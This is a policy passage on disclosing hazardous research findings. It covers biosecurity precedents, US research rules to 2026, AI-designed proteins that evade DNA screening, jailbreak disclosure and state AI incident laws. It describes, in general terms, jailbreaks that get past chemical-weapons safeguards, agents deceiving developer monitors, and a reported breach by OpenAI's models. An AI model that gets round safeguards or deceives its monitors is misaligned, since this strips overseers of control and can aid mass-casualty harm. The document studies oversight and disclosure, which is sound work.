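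Some board members were not persuaded. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained to NIH that the organisers had arranged the meeting in a way that favoured publication. Outsiders can't easily assess his complaint, because part of the evidence is a briefing they could not attend. But the board also had a narrower choice in March than in December, when it could recommend redaction on the assumption that someone would build a system for sharing the details. By March there was no such system, and redaction meant keeping the details from the public-health laboratories that could use them. A member who still thought the details were dangerous could therefore reasonably have voted to publish.

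Nobody is known to have misused the papers, but that is weak evidence for the claim, sometimes made, that the case was a false alarm. The worry was about an unlikely event with enormous consequences, so a few years without an incident would be the most likely outcome even if the worry was justified.

### The botulinum toxin sequence

In October 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers by Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health about a baby with botulism. The team reported that the baby's bacteria made a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in about 40 years, and that the available antitoxins did not neutralise it well. After consulting several federal agencies, the team and the journal withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until a treatment existed.

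This was an easier case for withholding than H5N1 because only a single sequence had to be left out, and it was clear that the sequence could be published once an effective antitoxin existed.

The central claim, which was the main reason for the secrecy, was wrong, or at least much overstated. Other laboratories needed the sequence or the bacteria to check it, and some complained that they could not get either. When scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and elsewhere studied the strain, they found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. In 2015 Maslanka and colleagues reported in the same journal that an existing antitoxin for one of those types neutralised it.

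The public therefore believed for well over a year that an untreatable toxin existed, and hospitals preparing for it would have worried about the wrong thing. The announcement may also have slightly weakened security, because would-be attackers could learn from it that this toxin was worth looking for. But the researchers couldn't have known in 2013 that later tests would be reassuring. If the toxin had resisted treatment, a delay of a year or two would have seemed worthwhile.

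Before the papers appeared, a second laboratory with the right security clearance could have found the mistake by testing the toxin against existing antitoxins. Anyone who withholds a result because it is dangerous is making a factual claim about the danger. That claim needs at least as much checking as the rest of the paper, because ordinary readers can't check it.

### US policy from 2012 to 2025

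The H5N1 dispute showed that the government had no regular way of spotting such work before it reached a journal. On 29 March 2012, the first day of NSABB's second meeting, the government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, and required federal agencies to look for such experiments among the projects they funded. If other measures could not make an experiment safe enough, the agency could classify the work, stop funding it or ask the scientists to redact their results.

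A second policy, in 2014, made universities and institutes responsible for reviewing their own work. That October, the government paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them.

In May 2024 the United States Government (2024) merged these policies into one. It defined dual-use research of concern as work that can be "reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technology that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. An outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would generally expect it to occur with a non-trivial likelihood. The experts need not be confident that it will occur, but a technically possible outcome that is highly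 unlikely does not count.

The 2024 policy sorted research into two categories. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern on a listed agent, and the funding agency could approve it. Category 2 was research expected to create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning one that scientists had made more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. It also covered work with extinct pandemic pathogens. A department-level panel had to review Category 2 proposals before the agency decided.

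The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which directed officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to draft guidance for suspending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's instructions for carrying out the policy.

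The 120-day deadline passed at the start of September 2025 without a replacement, as Reason (2025) pointed out that month. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In the meantime, researchers faced a broad suspension with no settled procedure for deciding which projects it covered.

### What applies in late 2026

The July policy from the United States Government (2026) replaces the 2024 policy, along with the older ones from 2012, 2014 and 2017. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which earlier policies allowed if the benefits justified the risks. The ban covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could have serious consequences for society. These outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The policy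 no longer uses a list of pathogens, so the definition can apply to any pathogen.

A project that could produce one of these outcomes may still receive funding, but only after a new independent body has reviewed it to make sure it stays outside the ban.

| Reviewer | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator | Tells the funder if the proposal may be in scope | Attests in writing, before applying, whether the proposal is in scope |
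| Institution's review body | Confirms the category and drafts a plan to reduce risk, once the funder is considering the proposal | Helps with a first risk-benefit analysis before the application, and a full one if the funder is considering it |
| Funding agency | Decides on Category 1 itself and refers Category 2 upwards | Checks the attestations and refers potentially dangerous work to the new body |
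| Higher review | A panel at the funder's department | One body for the whole government, which should reply within 90 days |

The new body is supposed to include specialists in subjects such as microbiology, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. Its members must be named and free of conflicts of interest, and it must report publicly each year on its recommendations. NSABB has no role in the policy.

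Journals have very few duties under the policy. Editors "could consider" reviewing manuscripts on potentially dangerous work more strictly than usual, and authors must describe their precautions in the cover letter if a journal asks them to. A plan to reduce a project's risks may include telling the publisher before submitting a paper. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but the policy doesn't specify who decides whether a particular result does, or how the institution could share it with someone who needs it.

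The United States Government recognises that information can cause harm, since an information hazard may be one of the serious consequences that bring research within the ban. But the research must involve a biological agent. Purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, is outside the ban unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A separate group of officials is to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

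Much of this review system may not exist yet. The new review body was due by 18 October 2026. The agencies' guidance to institutions was due by 17 November, though another passage of the policy gives them 180 days, which would move that deadline to mid-January 2027. Institutions also have until mid-January to set up their own review bodies. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still placed the policy under future changes and mentioned no NIH guidance.

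The suspension under the 2025 order continues until both the guidance and the review body are in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that projects the agency has flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Other rules still apply, including the regulations on who may possess the most dangerous pathogens and the export controls that can also apply to a model's output.

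An American scientist who gets an alarming result in December 2026 knows that the government may refuse or withdraw funding, but has much less guidance on what to do with the result.

Scientists disagree about the new policy. ASM, the main American society for microbiologists, objected that its broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of such research, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials interpret it. ASPR, the government's preparedness office, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy is not meant to impede scientists from conducting or publishing basic or applied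 research. Even if that is the intention, a tuberculosis researcher whose project has stopped has good reason to avoid any work that might look similar.

### Why review often comes too late

Critics have complained since 2012 that review happens after the dangerous knowledge exists. In the H5N1 case, NIH had approved the projects, the teams had finished the experiments and Fouchier had spoken about them in public before NSABB saw a manuscript. By then, at least a dozen people in two laboratories, plus editors and peer reviewers, knew the details, so the board could only influence how many more people learned them.

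Review before funding is an improvement on review at publication because reviewers can stop an experiment before it produces a dangerous result. They can also ask a scientist to use a weakened strain or answer the same question in a safer way, whereas a journal can only print, cut or reject what it receives.

But early review can't catch everything. The botulinum result began with a sick baby, and nobody applying for a grant could have predicted it. Experiments can also move into the restricted area unexpectedly. Both recent policies require scientists to stop when that happens, and the 2026 policy gives them 24 hours to report it if the work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Stopping prevents the next step, but the policy does little about what the scientists have already learned.

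Some work also avoids early review because it has no federal funding. In January 2018, a team at the University of Alberta described in *PLOS ONE* how it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. A private firm had funded the research and horsepox was not on the American list, so the US policy did not apply. That left the publisher as the only reviewer that could still act on the risks. The journal's committee on dual-use research approved the paper, but critics thought it made smallpox easier to recreate.

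The 2026 policy narrows this gap a little. Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must also look for such work among their privately funded projects and report it each year. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although refusing may hurt its chances of later federal funding.

### Relying on scientists to report themselves

Almost every later step depends on the principal investigator recognising the problem. The 2024 policy made investigators and institutions responsible for identifying research within its scope, though funding agencies could ask their own questions.

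Investigators know their experiments best, so it makes sense to ask them first whether their work could be misused. But they may be poor judges of misuse, since most have spent their careers thinking about how to cure diseases. They also have a reason to answer no, because a yes means more paperwork, a wait of perhaps three months and the possibility that the funder refuses. The institution is a weak check because it also wants the grant. Under the 2026 policy, its review body needs at least five members without a conflict of interest in the research under review, but they may all work for the same university.

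The new policy tries to change these incentives. A scientist or institution that deliberately submits a false attestation can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The independent body may also audit up to 25% of the attestations in which a scientist answered no. Even at that maximum rate, most wrong answers would not be examined in a given round, and auditors would have to notice the others from the paperwork. The real rate will probably be much lower, since federal agencies receive tens of thousands of life-science proposals a year and the same body also has to review the difficult cases.

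Heavy penalties work best when people can tell what the rule requires. These definitions are broad, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Cautious scientists may flag or abandon harmless work, while careless ones still answer no when asked whether their work is covered. Worked examples of projects that are and aren't covered, like those in the guidance to the 2024 policy, would help.

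### AI-designed proteins and controlled access

The closest biological precedent for an external audit of an AI model is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, October 2025). Researchers from Microsoft, DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and biosecurity organisations tested a safeguard, found that it failed, and helped to repair it before publishing.

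The safeguard was the software used to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories send a supplier the sequence they want, and many suppliers compare it with known dangerous sequences before making the DNA. AI design tools can propose proteins that may work like a known protein but have a different sequence. The team wanted to know whether screening would still detect the DNA for such proteins.

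The team used openly available AI tools to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, including toxins and parts of viruses, then ran the designs through four screening programs. It did not make any of the proteins, so the study tested whether the software would flag a suspicious order but not whether the product would be harmful.

The programs recognised the original proteins well but did much worse on the altered versions, where results varied widely from program to program. The weakest flagged only about a quarter of them. After the makers updated their software, the programs flagged about 72% of the altered versions on average, and about 97% of those that were predicted by computer to be most likely to work like the original.

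The 97% figure is more relevant to safety because a protein that doesn't work is no threat. But it depends on predictions of which proteins work. If those predictions are poor, some dangerous proteins may be among the 28% that the updated software still missed. Laboratory tests on the real toxins could show whether they are, but would create the hazard that the study avoided. Tests on harmless proteins are a safer way to check the predictions.

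Microsoft's researchers had noticed the problem in 2023 and treated it much like a software vulnerability. They told a small group of suppliers, screening companies and government officials, and worked with them in confidence for about ten months while the screening companies developed and distributed the updates. The study appeared roughly two years after the work began, a far longer embargo than most people who find software vulnerabilities would accept. There was no fixed deadline. The screening companies took part in the study and had little reason to stall, which an auditor can't always count on.

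*Science* published the method and the overall results but left out the altered sequences and some of the code. The omitted material went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva that has rules for access to it.

- A researcher who wants the withheld material applies to IBBIS, giving a name, an affiliation and the intended use.
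- A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant and the purpose are legitimate.
- The material is divided into tiers by hazard, from fairly harmless summaries up to sensitive data and software, and approval for one tier does not open the rest.
- Approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.
- IBBIS can release material to everyone once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

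Microsoft also gave IBBIS money to maintain the service. The funding matters because somebody has to answer requests and guard the files long after the authors have moved on to other work.

These rules solve several of the problems that blocked the H5N1 plan. IBBIS is not a US agency, so the Freedom of Information Act does not cover its files, and foreign scientists may trust it more than they would trust the US government. The journal agreed to the arrangement before publication, so editors did not have to rely on a promise that someone would build a system later. Export controls could still restrict some transfers, and IBBIS has no police powers. If an approved user passes on a file, IBBIS can end that person's access and perhaps sue, but it can't get the file back.

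The case was also easier than H5N1 because most readers of the *Science* paper can understand and use its conclusions without the sequences, whereas laboratories watching for dangerous flu viruses needed to know which changes to look for. Probably few enough people need the withheld data for a committee to vet them. The same system might not cope during an outbreak, when hundreds of laboratories could apply in the same week.

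Better screening also does nothing about suppliers that never installed the update or never screened orders at all, which are as easy to get past as they were before the study. New federal rules require NIH-funded researchers to buy from suppliers that comply with the rules, starting on 13 July 2027 for synthetic DNA and 11 October 2027 for machines that make DNA in a laboratory. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the rules leave out buyers without federal money, and that including them would take an act of Congress.

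## Which of these rules fit findings about AI models?

Neither software disclosure nor biosafety review fits every finding from an AI audit, because each grew up around a different kind of hazard.

| | Software disclosure | Biosafety review |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone fix the hazard? | Usually, with a corrected version | Rarely, and a treatment or vaccine can take years |
| Can one party fix it? | Yes, the vendor, though users must install the fix | No, it takes drug makers, laboratories and health agencies |
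| How fast will others find it? | In older studies, others found about 6% to 22% of the flaws, and AI has probably raised that | Nobody has a comparable figure, and repeating the work takes a laboratory |
| Can anyone recall released copies? | An update can replace the faulty program, but published details stay public | No, a published method stays available |
| Who decides? | The finder chooses the publication date | The funder before the work, the author and the journal after it |
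| When does review happen? | After the discovery | Mostly before the experiment |
| What happens if nobody decides? | The finder publishes at the deadline | A proposal gets no money, but a finished, unclassified paper can still appear |

Unless someone decides otherwise, an AI auditor bound by terms like OpenAI's 2025 clauses must keep a finding secret, while an auditor without a contract can publish it.

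### One audit with three findings

Suppose a company offers a hosted model, which runs only on the company's own servers, and a smaller model that anyone can download. An auditor tests both. By 1 February 2027 it has three findings:

- The hosted model has discovered a serious flaw in a file-conversion program that many hospitals use.
- A certain way of wording questions gets the hosted model to give chemical-weapons advice that its safeguards should block.
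- The downloadable model gives novices real help with a biological threat, compared with novices who have only the internet.

A 90-day deadline for all three would end on 2 May.

### The software flaw

The deadline works well for the flaw in the hospital program. The auditor reports it to the maintainers on 1 February. If they release a fix on 13 March, the auditor can give hospitals 30 days to install it and publish the details on 12 April. If the maintainers do nothing, the auditor publishes on 2 May, and hospitals can at least switch the program off.

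Ninety days may be too long, because anyone with access to the same model could ask it to search the same program for flaws. The maintainers would have until 3 March under the 30-day limit that Anthropic will apply to severe flaws from 2027. If the hosted model is not yet public, a contract like OpenAI's could also stop the auditor from telling the maintainers about the flaw.

Biosafety review would help mainly before the test, when a reviewer could ask the auditor to use a practice network instead of real software. After the discovery, a committee can't repair the program, and its review may delay the people who can. The new US review body for biology is supposed to reply within 90 days, so a similar body's answer about this flaw could arrive on the day of the deadline.

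### The safeguard weakness

A hosted model is in one respect easier to repair than ordinary software, because the developer can change it for everyone at once. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI took one business day to fix two flaws that the US government's testing centre found in ChatGPT Agent. Those flaws were partly conventional software problems, but Britain's AI Security Institute also found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and its reports led to fixes.

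Safeguard repairs are harder to verify. A model's answers vary, and a filter that blocks the auditor's exact wording may miss a paraphrase. Suppose the auditor's method succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts before the fix and in none of 100 afterwards. The true success rate could still be about 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. At that rate, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97^50) of succeeding at least once. The auditor would need about 3,000 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 0.1%. The auditor and developer should therefore agree in advance on what counts as fixed.

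Developers and researchers disagree about how long such repairs take. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards) because fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer may be able to block one method within days and still be years away from a model that nobody can jailbreak. A 90-day deadline is therefore reasonable for blocking a specific method, but not for making a model immune to all jailbreaks.

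If the developer has done nothing by 2 May, the auditor shouldn't publish the jailbreak's wording. Publishing a software flaw lets the program's users protect themselves, but the potential victims of a chemical attack can't use the wording to protect themselves. The auditor could instead publish the fact that the safeguard fails and how often. This would put some pressure on the developer, though probably less than the threat of full publication.

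Biosafety practice offers a better way to handle the details. The auditor could deposit the questions and answers with an organisation like IBBIS, which gives vetted researchers access to withheld biological data, but someone would have to set up and pay for an equivalent service for jailbreaks. The developer should get the full report immediately, without waiting for a committee, because it may be able to fix the problem in a day.

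### The downloadable model

The deadline fails for the biological finding because the developer can't change the copies on other people's computers. It can release a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. The new version may not stay safe either. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that filtering the data used to train open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training by users might undo it.

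A deadline is useful only if someone can fix the problem before it passes. Publishing the details on 2 May would give attackers instructions without changing the model. Attackers could learn which model to download even from a general announcement. But DNA suppliers and health agencies could use the 90 days to prepare if someone told them about the finding.

Biosafety review fits better in principle. Reviewers would ask whether the danger is real, who needs the details and whether publication would do more good than harm. They could also have a second group check the result before anyone raised an alarm, a step missing from the botulinum case.

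This only works, though, if an institution has the authority to decide and a secure way to share the details. The US policy on dangerous biological research mostly leaves out purely computational work, and a privately funded auditor may never apply for a federal grant. Journal editors won't review the result either if the auditor publishes it on its own website. War on the Rocks points out that biology, unlike cybersecurity, has no established channels for sharing such information between government and industry. Like the H5N1 reviewers, the auditor could end up with no system for sharing what it withheld.

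The review would also come too late to stop the model's release, and the developer's best chance to prevent the harm was before anyone could download the model.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) adapt software disclosure to systems that everyone expects to make mistakes. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The developer states both in a model card, a public document describing the model's purpose, expected performance and known limits.

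For example, the model card for a malware detector might state that it misses no more than 10% of malicious files. A single missed virus is then not a flaw, but missing 30% of a fair sample of malicious files is good evidence of one.

The process has four steps:

1. The finder submits examples of the model's behaviour and argues that they violate the card.
2. The developer checks whether the examples support the claim and whether the behaviour is in scope.
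3. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can ask for the developer's confidential data, for instance to check whether the finder's examples are unrepresentative.
4. If the report succeeds, an automated system keeps the examples and tests later versions against them, because a repaired flaw can return.

Cattell and colleagues don't set a deadline of their own, but they cite a 2023 case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days.

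This process suits the safeguard weakness in the example if the developer promises in the hosted model's card to block chemical-weapons advice. It may not cover the downloadable model at all. If the developer states in that model's card that it has no protections, the model is behaving as described when it helps a novice with a pathogen. The proposal does extend a card to uses that become common, even if the developer didn't plan them, but this would cover building a biological weapon only if that became common. The developer also writes the card, so it can avoid some reports by promising less.

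The organisers of a hacking contest tried out the process in August 2024 at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas. In two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). The panel that judged the reports and paid out $7,400 was drawn largely from the model's own safety programme, so the trial is weak evidence of how well an independent panel would work.

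It did show how much work the judging takes. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. Most reports failed the first check, often because they contained a single bad answer rather than evidence of a systematic problem. The panel introduced $50 prizes for interesting single examples, alongside $500 prizes for systematic failures. Participants then submitted so many single jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying for them after the first day. One security engineer, at first frustrated by rejections, learned to demonstrate systematic failures and won $2,350. The judges also found that whether an answer was harmful could depend on the user's purpose or on local law and culture.

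Requiring statistical evidence is a particular problem with hazardous findings, because an auditor who has to prove that a model often gives chemical-weapons advice may have to collect dozens of dangerous answers. Keeping only the scores would reduce the danger but give the automated system less to retest.

### What developers have adopted

Developers have so far adopted parts of the reporting process but not the independent panel. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

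The largest developers are not consistently better. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks by August 2026. Their reward programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks required a non-disclosure agreement, and the companies graded the reports themselves against unpublished criteria. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks is closer to ordinary software disclosure. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement and can publish it after coordinating the timing with the company. Anthropic has also published a severity scale for these jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

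A company may have reasons to ignore reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a risk could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the model gave step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This doesn't prove that the company feared a lawsuit, since an understaffed team might have responded the same way.

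Reporting has become easier since June 2026, when *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced an online form for flaws in any AI system. The form has up to 30 questions, six of them required. It accepts hazards that have not yet caused harm and doesn't require a violation of a model card, so it could be used to report the finding about the downloadable model. The finder can download the report or send it to selected developers, databases and coordinators, including CERT/CC, the long-established coordinator for software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's staff will review reports they receive this way and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

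Sending one report to many organisations saves work, but it also spreads anything dangerous in the report. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and the system does not store reports centrally. If a report involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the user to the proper authorities, since merely possessing such material can be a crime. The form's opening questions do not include a similar stop for weapons information. An auditor should therefore describe a biological finding only in general terms on the form, and arrange separately for a trusted recipient to see the evidence.

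Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute broadly welcomed public programmes for reporting jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But they warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of effort and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

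A second plan deals with abilities that nobody can patch. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) proposes a coordinator, preferably inside the US government, to receive evidence that an AI model has a dangerous ability. The coordinator would pass serious reports to "defenders", meaning anyone who can reduce the harm. These could include government agencies, other AI companies and DNA suppliers. The aim is to give them as much time as possible to prepare before the public hears about the ability.

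The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts. It estimates that a 15-person office could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million. Reports would cover the tests, their results and the developer's precautions, but leave out the model's architecture and training methods, which a thief could use to build a rival system.

One of the proposal's two scenarios resembles the biological finding in the example. Academic researchers test an AI tool for biological design before its release and discover that it can help design pathogens. The developer reports this to the coordinator, which alerts a group led by the defence and health departments. The group checks the finding in a government laboratory. Agencies then work with DNA suppliers on better screening and consider using the tool to develop vaccines. In the scenario, a much wider range of people could have a similar tool within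 six to 12 months.

A warning about a hosted model could give defenders a similar amount of time. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the US government's testing centre found DeepSeek V4 Pro, a downloadable Chinese model, to be about eight months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If the gap in biology is similar, defenders who hear about a new ability in a hosted model have perhaps eight months before anyone can download a model with it. They don't have that time if the auditor first finds the ability in a downloadable model, although they can still limit the damage.

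The United States has adopted only pieces of this plan. IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* turned it into a request that Congress fund a clearinghouse at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency. There is no sign that Congress has done so. The proposal was also meant to strengthen a 2023 executive order that required some developers to report test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. More recent federal initiatives have called for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, which would help with the hospital program but not with the biological finding. In industry, the Frontier Model Forum has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share safeguard information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public figures on how much the members use the arrangement.

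Some of the objections come from the proposal itself. Many of the experts thought existing definitions of a dangerous ability were too vague. Even a label such as "high" risk could mean ten expected deaths to one official and a thousand to another. Companies that fear penalties might report everything, while others might report too little because they are unsure of their legal protection. Companies also worry that the government would leak their secrets, and an auditor under a non-disclosure agreement may not be free to report.

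Giving a government this role creates further problems. An agency that learns about a new hacking ability might want to use it for attacks, which is also a worry about China's reporting rules. Checking a biological finding in a laboratory could create the pathogen that the auditor was worried about. And a coordinator in Washington may have little influence over a model that a Chinese company released.

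O'Brien and colleagues suggest time limits for developers to report an ability, but set no date by which the coordinator must act or tell the public. A slow agency could therefore keep the biological finding secret indefinitely. One solution would be to set a deadline for the decision instead of the repair. For example, the coordinator might have 14 days to put a named agency in charge and 90 days to publish a general warning, unless the agency explained in writing to an independent reviewer why it needed longer. The dangerous details could stay private after that date.

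## Who must report a finding today?

The main laws on advanced AI in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union put reporting duties on developers. None requires an outside auditor to tell a government about a hazardous finding, and developers mostly have to report only after a model has done harm.

Two of the four laws are in force as of December 2026. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Most of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

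| Law | Does a test result count as an incident? | Who must report? | Deadline | Can the report stay private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Rarely | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, it is exempt from the public records law |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Rarely | Developer | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, same exemption |
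| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Rarely | Developer | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, same exemption |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Only if the test leads to serious harm | Developer | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days | Mostly, since authorities must protect confidential information |

### California

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds of incident:

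- theft or alteration of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its answers), or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

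A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

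Every kind of incident except deception requires actual harm, so proof that a model could help someone build a weapon doesn't count. Deception counts even if it harms nobody, but the law leaves out deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers regularly provoke models into deceiving them, so without this exception the state would receive a flood of reports about experiments that went as planned. But an auditor would also use a carefully designed test to show that a model can reliably evade monitoring, and the developer doesn't have to report that result as an incident.

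The auditor in the earlier example finds a flaw in a hospital program, a way past a chemical-weapons safeguard, and a downloadable model that helps novices with a biological threat. None of these is a critical safety incident, and the downloadable model may be too small for SB 53 to cover its developer at all. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act might apply to the hospital program, but only once someone exploits the flaw.

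Some audit findings could still qualify. An embedded auditor reading old logs might discover that an agent deceived the developer's monitors during ordinary work. A model might also deceive them during a biology test that wasn't designed to elicit deception. If a model deceives the auditor's own software in a remote test, the developer probably doesn't have to report it, because the definition covers only the developer's controls and monitoring.

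The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The California Legislature did not specify whether receiving an auditor's report counts as discovery. A company that accepts the report has presumably discovered the incident, but one that disputes the auditor's interpretation could argue that it hasn't.

Members of the public can report incidents through the same office, so an auditor could too. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. The law does not clearly release an auditor from a confidentiality agreement to make such a report. The exception in OpenAI's published clauses covers disclosures that the law requires, and an auditor's report is optional.

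Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state may share them with the federal government, the governor, the legislature or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. That should give outsiders their first official information on how developers use the system.

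The narrow definition has already affected one case. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not trigger mandatory reporting. The only external investigation, by METR and Redwood Research, was voluntary. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, and the researchers could not query the main model involved.

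### Other ways a finding can surface

A finding that isn't an incident may still reach the state or the public through SB 53's other requirements. When a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. If an auditor finds a serious gap in the monitoring of internal agents, the gap should appear in this summary if the developer includes it in the assessment.

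The developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These descriptions are close to the labels that would help readers of audit reports, but the developer writes them itself.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If an auditor has shown a developer that its biological safeguards fail, the developer takes a legal risk by telling customers that they work. It can avoid that risk by saying nothing about the safeguards, unless another rule requires a statement. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer with a plausible objection to the auditor's method has some protection.

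New York and Illinois have similar rules on all of these points.

### New York and Illinois

Both states adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the exception for tests designed to elicit deception. Their 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach if the breach fell outside that definition.

In both states, the time limit for reporting can start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A credible report from an auditor could therefore start it before the developer has finished its own investigation.

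Suppose an embedded auditor shows a developer on 1 March 2027 that an agent deceived the company's monitors during ordinary work, and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer would have until 4 March to tell New York and Illinois, and until 16 March to tell California. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states would require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

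The penalties are modest, at up to $1 million per violation in California and, in New York and Illinois, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. In all three states, only the attorney general can bring a case under these laws, so an auditor who thinks a company has hidden an incident can't use them to sue.

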